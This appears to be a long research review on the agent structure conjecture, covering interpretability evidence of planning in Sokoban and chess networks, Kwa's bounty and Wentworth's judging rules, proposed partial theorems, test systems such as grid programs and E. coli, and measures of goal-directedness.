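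Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the planning algorithm from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the board, and they found that 59 of them hold the planned paths. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

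The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained independently. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

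Their findings support the claim that this network searches, but less clearly that it divides into three parts. The weights that extend a path also encode how a move changes a box's position, so the model of the game and the search overlap, somewhat as they do in Flint's mixed program. The goal isn't all in one place either. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, yet the activations along a path don't reflect its length. The network tends to choose short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

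The rest of the goal comes partly from the network's input, because every observation includes the target squares. The network can plan for many arrangements of targets, so its search is retargetable to that extent. A stronger test of this would give it a different kind of goal, such as lining up the boxes along a wall.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, a transformer that chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. A probe of the network's activations predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The researchers then took activations from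 a slightly altered position and substituted them on the square where that later move would land. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%.

Search requires comparing several lines of moves, not just looking ahead along one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternatives. Disrupting the squares involved in one of two lines often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the signal for the seventh was faint.

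Cruz's results partly support the argument from reuse. One component was important for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network applies a similar procedure at different distances ahead. But the same component mattered most in puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square, and much less in other positions. The network seems to have several partly specialised forms of look-ahead, which fits Vendrov's point that a transformer can't easily reuse one procedure within a single pass.

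Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, look-ahead worked much as usual. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Shifting its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

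The late layers that override these solutions also make the network a much better player. In a tournament between versions that chose moves from different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer had a rating of 1670. The network's strength therefore seems to come from a mixture of look-ahead and heuristics. A theorem that capable systems contain a search process would not imply that the search determines what they do.

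### Why these cases do not generalise

The studies show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. This refutes the claim that networks trained in this way can only learn heuristics, but it doesn't show that good performance requires planning. Researchers chose the Sokoban network because its behaviour already suggested planning, and Jenner and colleagues chose chess positions where look-ahead was especially likely. Leela is also an unusual case because its network is trained to match the moves that a tree search visits most often, and it might have learned to look ahead partly for that reason.

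The architecture probably matters too. The Sokoban network repeats the same computation on every square and runs its layers several times per move, so its designers built in the reuse that Wentworth's argument requires. Both networks have activations that correspond to squares of a board, which made their plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but write that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". Finding planners in more networks would make the conjecture more plausible, but a theorem would also have to cover equally good players that nobody has trained or examined.

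## What would count as partial progress

Each existing theorem proves at most part of the agent structure conjecture, and it isn't obvious how much any part is worth. The only public attempt to set a price on a partial result seems to be a bounty that Thomas Kwa offered in 2022.

### The bounty

Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise theorem statement and beat Wentworth to a full proof. He would also accept a disproof, but only with a proof of a "well-motivated weaker statement". He promised to reward partial contributions in proportion. The bounty was to fall to zero as about 12 months passed and as Wentworth completed *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, a series of posts meant to lead up to the theorem.

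If the bounty fell at a steady rate, someone who did half of the work after six months would have earned $1,250. But Kwa's wording doesn't define what counts as half of the work.

There is no sign that anyone won the bounty. None of the posts Kwa published on LessWrong between May 2022 and September 2026 has a title announcing an award, but none has a title announcing the bounty either, so he may have announced both somewhere else. None of the eight posts in Wentworth's series is titled as the theorem. In October 2022, in *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, Wentworth was still asking whether anyone would prove "some version of this conjecture", and whether someone else would do it if he didn't focus on it. Under its terms, the bounty expired around the middle of 2023.

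### Wentworth's rules for judging

Other people who were considering prizes asked Wentworth to judge the entries. He called this a big ask. Good alignment problems are usually not fully formalised, he said, so the judge has to do a lot of stressful work explaining to entrants why their "solution" doesn't solve the intended problem. An entry for this problem would come with its own definitions of "world model" and "search", and even a flawless proof would be of little use if those definitions were wrong.

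He was willing to judge the prize on two conditions. The announcement had to link to his explanation of the problem and borrow from it, and if there were more than about four entries, someone else had to screen out those that made the mistakes he had listed. He wanted to avoid disappointing many enthusiastic newcomers who had misunderstood the question.

His first rule is that behavioural equivalence gets no credit, so the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem would each earn nothing.

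Under the second rule, a proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. Wentworth models such a disproof on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that one particular formal system, if consistent, cannot prove some truths of arithmetic, and his argument carries over to any other system that can express enough arithmetic.

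An equivalent argument about agents would give a recipe for producing capable systems without agent structure in any plausible framework. Flint's method of entangling a planner with its world model is a step towards such a recipe. But it assumes that both parts use gradient descent, and it shows only that entangled systems exist, which is not enough because Wentworth's conclusion allows for rare exceptions. Wentworth did tell Flint that a single physical counterexample could be enough in principle, since it would at least not depend on the details of one framework.

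Altair writes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that it would be "equally exciting" to prove that a policy can perform robustly well without being at all agent-structured.

Under Wentworth's third rule, entrants can add conditions to the premise, and the judge decides afterwards whether those conditions are too restrictive. Wentworth thought hindsight was important for this decision and that the judge should explain it.

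### What half a result would earn

These rules describe a full solution and leave a lot undecided about partial ones. Kwa's statement has two parts, so a proof that capable policies store a world model, with nothing proved about search, might be worth half of the bounty, or much less if search is the harder part. Someone else might write a precise statement that everyone accepts but fail to prove it. This could be a larger contribution than the partial proof, because most of the objects in Altair's sketch still lack definitions.

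Wentworth used a more generous standard a year earlier. *Selection Theorems* includes an argument that an agent with internal state may make trade-offs between several utility functions instead of maximising a single one. He admits that the argument reveals very little about world models or internal architecture and addresses "only one narrow aspect" of agents, but he still counts it as a selection theorem.

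The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues is clear progress by the 2021 standard. It fails the 2022 rules, both because the agent sees the whole state and because the conclusion depends only on the agent's policy. A later proof about agents' internals might still use the theorem as a step, but nobody can know this until someone completes such a proof, which could take much longer than the bounty's 12 months.

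In a post on prediction markets, Wentworth suggests a way to estimate the value of unfinished work. Researchers would commit to judging in a few years how important a line of research had been, and others would bet on their verdicts. A commenter, tailcalled, set up such markets on several approaches to alignment, with a plan to judge the approaches after four years. But these markets can only predict the judge's opinion, so they are useful only if the judge can assess the research well.

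The smaller questions listed in *Selection Theorems* are a good guide to partial progress. For world models, Wentworth asks whether the agent has one, what data structure can represent it, how it corresponds to the world, and how it relates to the physical stuff it is made of. Richens and colleagues give good answers to the middle two questions, since they recover a table of transition probabilities with a known maximum error. They don't answer the last one, so an answer to it would be a clearly defined contribution.

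### Altair's four alternatives

Altair recommends proving or disproving much simpler versions of the conjecture, even if a very general version is true. He describes four alternatives to his bound, each in one sentence.

One partial result would be a proof that policies which do better than average have some agent-like structure, but this is only true under further conditions. Suppose that action 1 is correct 60% of the time and action 0 is correct otherwise. The average over all policies is 50%, so a policy that always chooses action 1 does better than average despite having no structure. Cross's theorem avoids this problem by comparing a policy with every constant policy instead of with the average, but it shows only that the policy isn't a lookup table.

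A proof that the only optimal policy is the one with agent structure would be partial progress. Any ideal agent can be rewritten as a different program that takes the same actions, so the theorem would have to limit something besides performance, such as program length or computing time. It also wouldn't cover a policy that falls 1% short of the ideal.

Altair also suggests that agent structure may be formally undecidable. Proving this would show that there are limits to what inspectors can detect, but it wouldn't refute the conjecture. The proof would also require an exact definition of agent structure, which would probably be the more valuable part of the work.

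The last alternative is to prove that policies which perform well come to contain a model of their particular environment. In Altair's version, a world model starts without information about which world it is in and gains it from observations. Suppose we put a policy into one of 1,000 mazes and it has to work out which one. The theorem would imply that, once it has done so, its memory contains a map of that maze. Richens and colleagues consider an agent in one fixed environment, and that agent could have had the map from the start.

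### Comparing the results

The first nine rows of this table are proved, and the last five are Altair's alternatives and his original bound.

| Statement | Main assumption | What it delivers | About internals? | Allows errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | no other strategy dominates | beliefs and utilities that the agent acts as if it had | no | no |
| Good Regulator theorem | lowest possible entropy | actions that depend on the state | no | no |
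| Gooder Regulator theorem | optimal play using a limited memory | a stored belief about the world | yes | no |
| Internal Model Principle | an error of exactly zero | controller states that mirror the world | yes | no |
| Touchette and Lloyd | better results than any blind policy | information about the starting state | no | yes |
| Harwood on lookup tables | a short program with many correct answers | proof that it isn't a table of input-output pairs | yes | no |
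| Cross | a finite automaton more robust than any constant policy | a loop or a second absorbing state | yes | yes |
| Richens, Cifuentes, Lu and their colleagues | success at many goals about states | a world model that an observer can recover | no | yes |
| Nayebi on memory | low average regret on bets | memory that distinguishes histories | yes | yes |
| Better than average (unproved) | an above-average score | some agent structure | yes | yes |
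| Only the ideal agent (unproved) | an optimal score | all three parts | yes | no |
| Undecidability (unproved) | an exact definition of agent structure | a limit on detection | yes | not applicable |
| Model of the environment (unproved) | good performance in varied environments | a world model | yes | yes |
| Altair's bound (unproved) | good performance and a short description | all three parts | yes | yes |

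Only two of the proved results, those of Cross and Nayebi, concern internals and also allow imperfect performance. Neither shows that a system contains a complete component of an agent. The proved results that establish something closer to a world model either require perfect performance or leave open whether the agent stores it. None of the proved results establishes a search process, and only the coherence theorems include anything resembling a goal.

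### Some missing statements

The gaps in the table suggest the four intermediate theorems below. They are proposals, not published conjectures, and some may be false.

The first is a theorem about models that policies store, rather than models that can be recovered from them. It would apply to an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in which Richens and colleagues ran their experiments, if a policy's program and memory were limited to 50,000 bits in total. The 2,000 transition probabilities would fit, since they take 20,000 bits at 10 bits each. A plain record of 10,000 steps takes about 66,000 bits and wouldn't fit, and neither would a table of 100,000 one-bit answers about which goal to choose. The theorem would be that most policies that fit within the limit and perform well have an editable entry for each transition, so that changing the entry shifts their choices on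 every goal that depends on it.

Compression helps this proposal because the table's 50 answers about each transition switch only once. A program can therefore replace them with the position of the switch, which takes 6 bits. The compressed table is a list of estimated probabilities, which is a stored model. The main difficulty is that a program could scramble the list, so a proof would have to explain why most programs don't.

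The second proposal is a Gooder Regulator theorem for regulators that make small mistakes, which would extend the bound from the rain-ticket example to other sets of decisions. It would need a measure of how varied a set of decisions is, and a bound on the error in the stored belief in terms of that variety and the loss. It would also have to allow for irrelevant information in the memory.

The third kind of partial progress is about goals. Suppose a van's computer receives one of 1,000 destinations at the start of a trip, and can carry only 12 bits of memory from each junction to the next. If two destinations led to the same memory at the same junction, the van would end up in the same place either way and fail to reach one of them. Its memory must therefore identify the destination throughout the trip, which takes about 10 bits. A list of 30 turns would take 60 bits, so the computer can't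 store the list instead of the destination.

This argument works for a van that never fails or acts at random, although the code for a destination might change from junction to junction. The missing theorem would extend it to vans that sometimes fail and computers with more memory. It would still apply only to goals given to a system from outside, not to goals that training builds in.

The fourth kind of partial progress is about search. A short program can store good turns for one fixed city, so suppose the program gets a new map for every trip and reads it one road at a time. To be sure a route is the shortest, it usually has to read some roads on the routes it rejects, because an unread road might be a short cut. Computer scientists often use arguments like this to show how much of its input a program must read. We still lack a proof that a program that reads about the alternatives must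 also compare them as plans.

These settings are much simpler than those Wentworth's rules require, but each statement is precise enough, or nearly so, to prove or refute.

### Whether fixed targets come too early

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) gives a reason to be wary of such lists. Altair argues that his field is not really mathematics or science. It tries to understand a real phenomenon, as science does, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and it hasn't yet settled on the right mathematical objects. He doesn't think experiments would help him at this stage, because he lacks an understanding of information that people already have.

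On this view, researchers who aim at fixed intermediate theorems may spend years on the wrong definitions. The 12-bit limit, for example, may have nothing to do with why people store goals. A commenter on the essay suggested that understanding agents may require a theory of something broader, such as adaptivity. If so, even the three parts in the conjecture could be the wrong things to look for.

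Altair also hopes a theorem will help choose the definition of agent structure. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and many people found this a convincing reason to adopt it. If an intuitive criterion of robust optimisation implied one structure, that would be a similar reason to define agents by that structure. Researchers would lose this benefit if they fixed the definition first.

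One critic of the essay argued that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that researchers who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out whether their theory is wrong. Humans and current AI models are available for testing a theory of agency. The critic also thought that computation, Altair's favourite comparison, might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition.

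Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality. But he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so "there's not really anything to check". He had been working on the problem for more than three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

This is a fair answer for a new field, but researchers could give it indefinitely. Small fixed targets would let them check their work before they have a full theory. If a definition of "world model" doesn't lead to a theorem even in an environment with 20 states, that is some evidence against it.

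The history of computation also supports fixed targets more than Altair suggests. He describes Alan Turing's 1936 paper as an attempt to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing recalled that Turing was trying to solve a problem set by the mathematician David Hilbert. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that determines whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. Turing therefore had a fixed target, but one of its terms was undefined. To prove that no such procedure exists, he had to define "mechanical procedure".

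Alonzo Church reached the same answer in the same year with a very different definition, and Turing showed that the two definitions are equivalent. This made it much more plausible that the answer didn't depend on the choice of framework, and Wentworth asks for the same independence in a disproof. Like Hilbert's problem, Kwa's bounty set a target and left the definitions to the entrants. But mathematicians in 1936 mostly agreed on which familiar methods were mechanical procedures, whereas researchers still disagree about whether natural selection has a world model.

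## Systems on which a definition of agent structure could be tested

Testing a definition of struct, Altair's score for agent structure, would require systems whose internal organisation people already know and agree about, without relying on that definition. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests exact scores only for ideal agents and lookup tables, so a definition could score both correctly and still be wrong about everything in between.

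Researchers seem to have no shared set of test systems for agent structure, or for the related property of goal-directedness. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) had to test their measure against provisional standards. They explain that researchers define goal-directedness in different ways, which makes it hard to establish the right answer for any system.

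### Three programs that act alike

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on an open 4 by 4 grid, and its goal can be on any other square. There are 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of distinct start and goal squares. Three different programs could control the robot:

- A table lists a move for each of the 240 pairs.
- A rule compares coordinates. If the goal is in another column, the robot moves sideways towards that column. Otherwise it moves up or down towards the goal.
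- A planner stores a map of the 24 connections between neighbouring squares. Before each move, it searches the map for a shortest route, and it prefers to move sideways when several routes are equally short.

If we fill in the table by copying the planner's moves, all three programs make the same move for every pair. They therefore make the same trips, because each square along the way, paired with the goal, is also one of the 240 pairs.

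Now suppose a wall is put between the second and third squares of the bottom row, and all three programs observe it. The planner deletes that connection from its map, but the table and the rule cannot use the observation. They push against the wall forever whenever the robot starts on the bottom row and the goal is in a column on the other side of the wall. There are 4 × 8 = 32 such pairs of start and goal. The planner goes around the wall, and its new route is the same length as the old one for 24 of the pairs and two moves longer for the other 8.

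*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes goal-directed agents as typically able to get around obstacles, so the wall is a natural test, but a program can pass it without planning. If we add "when a wall blocks a sideways move, go up" to the rule, it again makes the same moves as the planner. It would fail only if someone put a wall somewhere else, such as in the top row. A larger table could handle walls in any arrangement. Walls can go in 24 places, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, arrangements, and a table with a move for every pair in every arrangement takes about a gigabyte.

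A good measure of structure should therefore score the planner higher than the table or the rule even before anyone adds a wall, when all three programs behave identically. It can't do this just by penalising long programs, because the table takes only 480 bits, probably less than the planner's code.

We can separate them by editing their internals. If we delete the same connection from the planner's map without adding a wall to the grid, the planner's move changes for 16 of the 240 pairs. Changing one entry in the table changes the move for one pair, and the rule has no stored connections to delete. But we can edit the planner this way only because we know where its map is. A general measure would have to find the map, so the test set should also include copies of the planner with meaningless variable names and a scrambled map.

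### A fourth program

The three programs are easy cases because most people would agree that only the planner has a world model and a search process. We can make a harder case by mixing modelling and planning, as Flint did with his parcel planner.

The fourth program stores one number for each square instead of a map. The goal's number is always 0. Before each move, the program repeatedly picks a square other than the goal at random, observes which neighbouring squares are open from there, and changes the square's number to one more than the lowest number among those neighbours. After enough updates, each number is the distance to the goal. The robot then moves to the open neighbour with the lowest number, again favouring sideways moves in a tie.

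This program makes the same moves as the planner, whether or not the wall is there. Its numbers don't contain a map of the grid, though one could argue that they are a model of it and that updating them is a search. If the goal is in the top left corner, all 16 numbers are the same with or without the wall, because the wall doesn't lengthen the shortest route from any square. The program goes around the wall only because it checks the grid again before each move.

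This program would score low under a definition that requires a stored model, but high under one that requires only that a program use information about the world to compare possible moves. Because the correct score depends on which definition we choose, we can't use this program to show that a measure is right, as we can with the first three.

### Networks compiled from known programs

Interpretability researchers also need systems with known answers and have built some. Tracr, a tool described in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), converts programs in a human-readable language called RASP into transformers. Because researchers have the program, they know which algorithm the network carries out and which parts do what.

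*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers of this kind. Researchers trained them to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr and one from earlier work on a language task. The training makes the networks more realistic than Tracr's direct output while keeping the algorithm known. The researchers used the collection to evaluate five methods of finding circuits. This tests claims about structure, because a method has to find the right components, not just predict the network's outputs.

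These networks would be useful examples of systems that are not agents. They turn one sequence of symbols into another and do not steer an environment, so a measure that gave them high scores would be suspect. For positive examples, someone could compile the grid programs. No shortest route on a 4 by 4 grid has more than 15 moves, even with walls, so a network of fixed depth should be able to carry out the planner's search. We would then have three networks that produce identical outputs using different, known algorithms.

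A measure that works on compiled networks may still fail on ordinary ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that findings from Tracr's synthetic transformers may not carry over to naturally trained networks. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) investigates whether a neural network can learn to translate compiled weights back into RASP code. Even if this worked perfectly, we would still have to decide whether the code describes an agent, as we do for the fourth grid program, whose code we already have.

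Trained networks that appear to plan, such as the Sokoban players, could supply more realistic cases. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of features for these networks, such as revising a plan when the route is blocked. But researchers inferred the networks' algorithms by studying them, so the algorithms are less certain than those of compiled programs.

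### The bacterium E. coli

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says his interest in agency began partly with the bacterium E. coli. Biologists describe it as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their mathematical models of it are systems of chemical reactions with some feedback loops, and Wentworth knows of no way to derive a goal or a world model from them.

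His example is how the bacterium finds sugar. Because it is so small, its measurements of the sugar around it are very noisy, and it has to follow the trend over time. In Wentworth's account, molecules on its surface gain chemical tags when they detect sugar and lose them at a regular rate. The number of tags stays high while the sugar concentration is rising and low while it is falling, but returns to a baseline if the concentration is steady. The bacterium keeps swimming when the trend is upwards, but stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction when it is downwards. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of E. coli, the bacteria soon gather around it.

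This mechanism alone is probably an easy case. Like the rule on the grid, it responds in a fixed way to one signal and never compares plans. But it does keep a trace of recent concentrations, so it would have a world model under a definition that counts any stored information about the world as one.

The whole bacterium is much harder to score. It has about 4,400 genes, and its other mechanisms might together be more like an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, emphasise that biologists have explained the goal-directed behaviour of bacteria without referring to intentions or representations. Both claims may be true, since an organism could be an agent in the first paper's broad sense without having the internal parts that the agent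 structure conjecture requires.

### Financial markets

Wentworth's other starting point was financial markets. An ideal market is inexploitable, meaning that no one can make a guaranteed profit by trading against it. The coherence theorems seem to imply that such a system maximises expected utility, so he looked for the market's utility function. He found a known result, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market may not have a utility function.

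A market's preferences can depend on its history. In Wentworth's example, a market starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends up with 150 of each. It might then exchange the two stocks at a rate of one for one or two for one, depending on the trades it made in between.

Suppose a market consists of two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. One always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and one third in Google, and the other does the opposite. If they are equally rich, the market has the same amount of money in each company, so one Apple share is worth one Google share. If earlier trades left the first trader with almost all the wealth, the market has almost twice as much money in Apple as in Google, so one Apple share is worth nearly two Google shares. The market's holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on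 those holdings can explain both prices.

A market would be a good test of the criterion sought in *Defining agents*, because we know a lot about the market's parts. They include people, each with a world model and goals, and the criterion should locate these individual traders even if it doesn't count the market as a further agent. We don't know whether it should count the market. Wentworth thinks a market is intuitively agent-like, and concludes that the coherence theorems give the wrong account of an ideal agent. Someone who trusted the theorems more could conclude that the market isn't a single agent.

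### Measures that use behaviour

Most proposed measures of goal-directedness are based only on behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The first is that the triangle is a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. The second is that it is an agent heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. The researchers gave the explanations equal prior probability and updated on the triangle's moves using Bayes' rule.

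When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because a balloon that far away is hard to reach by simple reactions. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device, which fits Altair's view of wall-following in mazes.

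These results seem sensible, but they don't show whether the measure detects structure. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so it had no internal structure to detect. Orseau and colleagues also left comparing their scores with human judgements to future work.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice between n actions, the score is

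max over β of E[log π_β(a)] − log(1/n).

Here a is the system's action and π_β(a) is its probability under a model in which the system pursues the goal with competence β. Suppose a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best model has the same probabilities, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. The average for a random guess is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and also if it always went away, because β can be negative.

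MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that acts completely at random scores 0 on their measure, and that no system can have a positive score for a goal it can't affect. These results are known answers of a kind, but they are about behaviour. The measure can also give very different scores to two almost identical policies if a different first move takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internals could avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they thought behavioural measures were more practical.

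In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate goal-directedness from ability by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model can estimate the height of one block, then calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If towers of two random blocks would average 14 cm, the model would average 17 cm by fully using its abilities, and its actual towers averaged 16 cm, its score would be (16 − 14)/(17 − 14), or about 0.67.

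Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show what is inside a model. On the open grid, the table, the rule and the planner would all score 1, since each always takes a shortest route.

### Measures that use internals

Xu and Rivera measure how likely a policy is to come from one selection process instead of another. They generated 10,000 small environments, solved half of them to get optimal policies, and used random policies for the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was that random policies stay in place more often.

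Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token in a text and others on only one or ten random tokens, as a rough equivalent of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could distinguish these copies from their internal activations, even when the copies were trained on a different set of maths problems. The labels are certain because Xu and Rivera trained the copies, but they describe only how each copy was trained. Nobody has shown that copies trained on fewer tokens have more agent structure.

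In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the system closest to the grid example. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

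On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 57.9% were right for the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, which a purely behavioural measure could not have shown.

But the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map. The whole grid was in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to carry some information about it. Arghal and colleagues also tried replacing activations with those from a grid where the robot or the goal was elsewhere. Doing this in a single layer didn't change the model's moves. Doing it in every layer at once did, but only at certain positions in the text. They conclude that establishing a causal link is still an open problem.

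The measures differ in what they examine and in whether they could separate the three grid programs before anyone adds a wall:

| Measure | What it scores | What it examines | What is known about the internals | Could it separate the three programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | whether a goal or simple reactions better explain the moves | behaviour | there are none | no |
| MacDermott and colleagues | how well a goal predicts actions | behaviour | simple policies, but the measure ignores how they work | no |
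| Everitt and colleagues | how fully a system uses its abilities | behaviour | not examined | no |
| Xu and Rivera | which selection or training process a system probably came from | policies, or activations in language models | how each system was produced | only with activations |
| Arghal and colleagues | how well moves fit a reconstructed map, and whether activations reveal plans | behaviour and activations | partly reconstructed | possibly |

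### When nobody agrees on the answer

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure could be objective. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. However, the two tasks used different data, so running each network on both datasets would presumably reveal which task it had learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence against reading goals from weights alone than against measuring goals at all.

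Their conceptual argument is stronger. If a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. An experimenter can rule out some of these by offering the mouse other food, but there are always more possibilities. Labelling the mouse's goal "cheese" in a test set would mean choosing one of these possibilities in advance.

The definition of an agent is also unsettled. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Orseau and colleagues discuss a network from the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without a tree search. They think it strongly invites description as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights. Under Wentworth's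 definition, its status as an agent would depend on whether it contains a world model and a search process. The two definitions could therefore classify the same test system differently.

People can agree more easily on how to rank systems than on how to score them. Wentworth expects a human to be closer to an ideal agent than E. coli is, and both to be much closer than a rock. Most people would probably accept this ranking, but a measure of complexity would produce the same one. A better test would include pairs in which the simpler system is the agent, such as the grid planner and a very large table.

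Some checks don't need an agreed score. For example, a measure should give a renamed and scrambled copy of a program the same score as the original. We can check this for the fourth grid program even if we disagree about what its score should be. Such checks can show that a measure is unreliable, but a measure that passes them could still be measuring something other than agent structure.
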